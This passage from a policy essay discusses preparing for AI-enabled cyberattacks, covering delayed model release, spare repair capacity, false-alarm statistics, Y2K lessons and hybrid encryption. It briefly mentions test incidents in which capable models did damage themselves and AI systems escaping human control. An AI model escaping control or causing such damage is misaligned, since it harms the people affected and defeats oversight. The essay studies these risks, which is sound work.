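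The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* similarly compares controlling AI with controlling nuclear weapons. Nuclear control took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation, and it was somewhat enforceable only because the weapons need enriched uranium. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, add that restricting models becomes less feasible as more developers can build them. They urge governments to also work on reducing harm from abilities that have already spread.

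Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying the open release of the most capable models and by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. Her examples of how to use the time include training the operators of power and water systems, building new models into widely used security software, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. She says she is not an expert in these fields and offers the list only as a sketch.

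Toner also raises the main objections herself. The buffer may be too short, the preparations may be too hard, or somebody may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer at all. AISI's July 2026 estimate of four to seven months suggests that the worry about the buffer's length was justified. In the start-date model, the buffer is a rough value for *T*, so it helps only those whose *R* is shorter. It also does not help when the best models do the damage themselves, as in the test incidents of 2026. Toner limits her argument to misuse by people and is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

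### Repair capacity kept ready

Nobody can choose *T*, but organisations can work on *R* before any warning comes. They can keep a current list of their systems, automate updates, practise switching to a backup, and build products whose encryption can be replaced by an update. However, INFORMS (2026) concludes that most enterprises cannot change their encryption quickly, or at all. It reports that an expired certificate (a digital document that proves a computer's identity) can crash a critical service, and that a routine update to a shared program can break others that depend on it.

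The earlier table can be used to estimate what such capacity is worth. If each month of exposure costs 1 million dollars, cutting the repair time from four years to one saves about 14 million on average. The danger takes five years to arrive on average, so the capacity is worth having if it costs less than about 2.8 million a year.

The objection is that the organisation pays every year and may get no benefit. Budgets for idle capacity are easy to cut after a few quiet years, and inventories go out of date, as the Air Force unit warned after Y2K. Fast updates are also risky, because a faulty correction that installs itself everywhere within an hour can do as much damage as an attack. But spare capacity is useful against dangers that nobody has predicted, so it depends less on a correct forecast than the other substitutes do.

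### False alarms

Any policy of acting early will produce false alarms. Suppose 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. The test will flag about 14 of every 100 models, and about two-thirds of those flagged will be harmless, even though the test is fairly good.

It may still be right to respond to a warning that is probably false. If ignoring a true warning costs a hundred times as much as responding to a false one, responding is worthwhile whenever the chance that the warning is true exceeds about 1 per cent. The Y2K break-even calculation works in the same way. But this method leaves out the effect of a false alarm on the response to later warnings. If a tenth of the organisations still responding stop after each false alarm, fewer than half will respond to the eighth warning, which may be true.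 It may therefore be better not to warn about some dangers, even if each would justify a response on its own.

Limited evidence suggests that experts lost credibility because of Y2K. Quiggin cites a survey from 2000 in which 63 per cent of 1,750 computing professionals and consumers thought the problem had been mostly hype. But the survey measured opinions about Y2K and did not show that those opinions led anyone to ignore a later warning.

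Modest responses lose less credibility when they prove unnecessary, so it makes sense to reserve more demanding ones for stronger evidence. Some modest responses also protect against mistakes in the warning. For example, a hybrid connection uses an old and a new encryption method together, so an attacker has to break both. Gupta and Rana (2026), in *GAUGE*, estimate that one such combination makes a break twenty times less likely and adds 2.3 kilobytes to the opening exchange. Its old method uses elliptic curves, so if the December 2026 rumours about such curves are right, the combination may be little stronger than the new method alone.

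Nothing visible happens after either a successful repair or a false alarm, so outsiders can't tell them apart. Quiggin wanted governments to evaluate preventive programmes afterwards for this reason. Australia's only official account of its Y2K programme was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits. Evaluation would be easier if organisations kept isolated, unrepaired copies of a few important systems. For Y2K, evaluators could have watched whether those copies failed in January 2000. For software flaws that attackers might exploit, testers could attack the unrepaired copies with each new AI model and publish how many were compromised.
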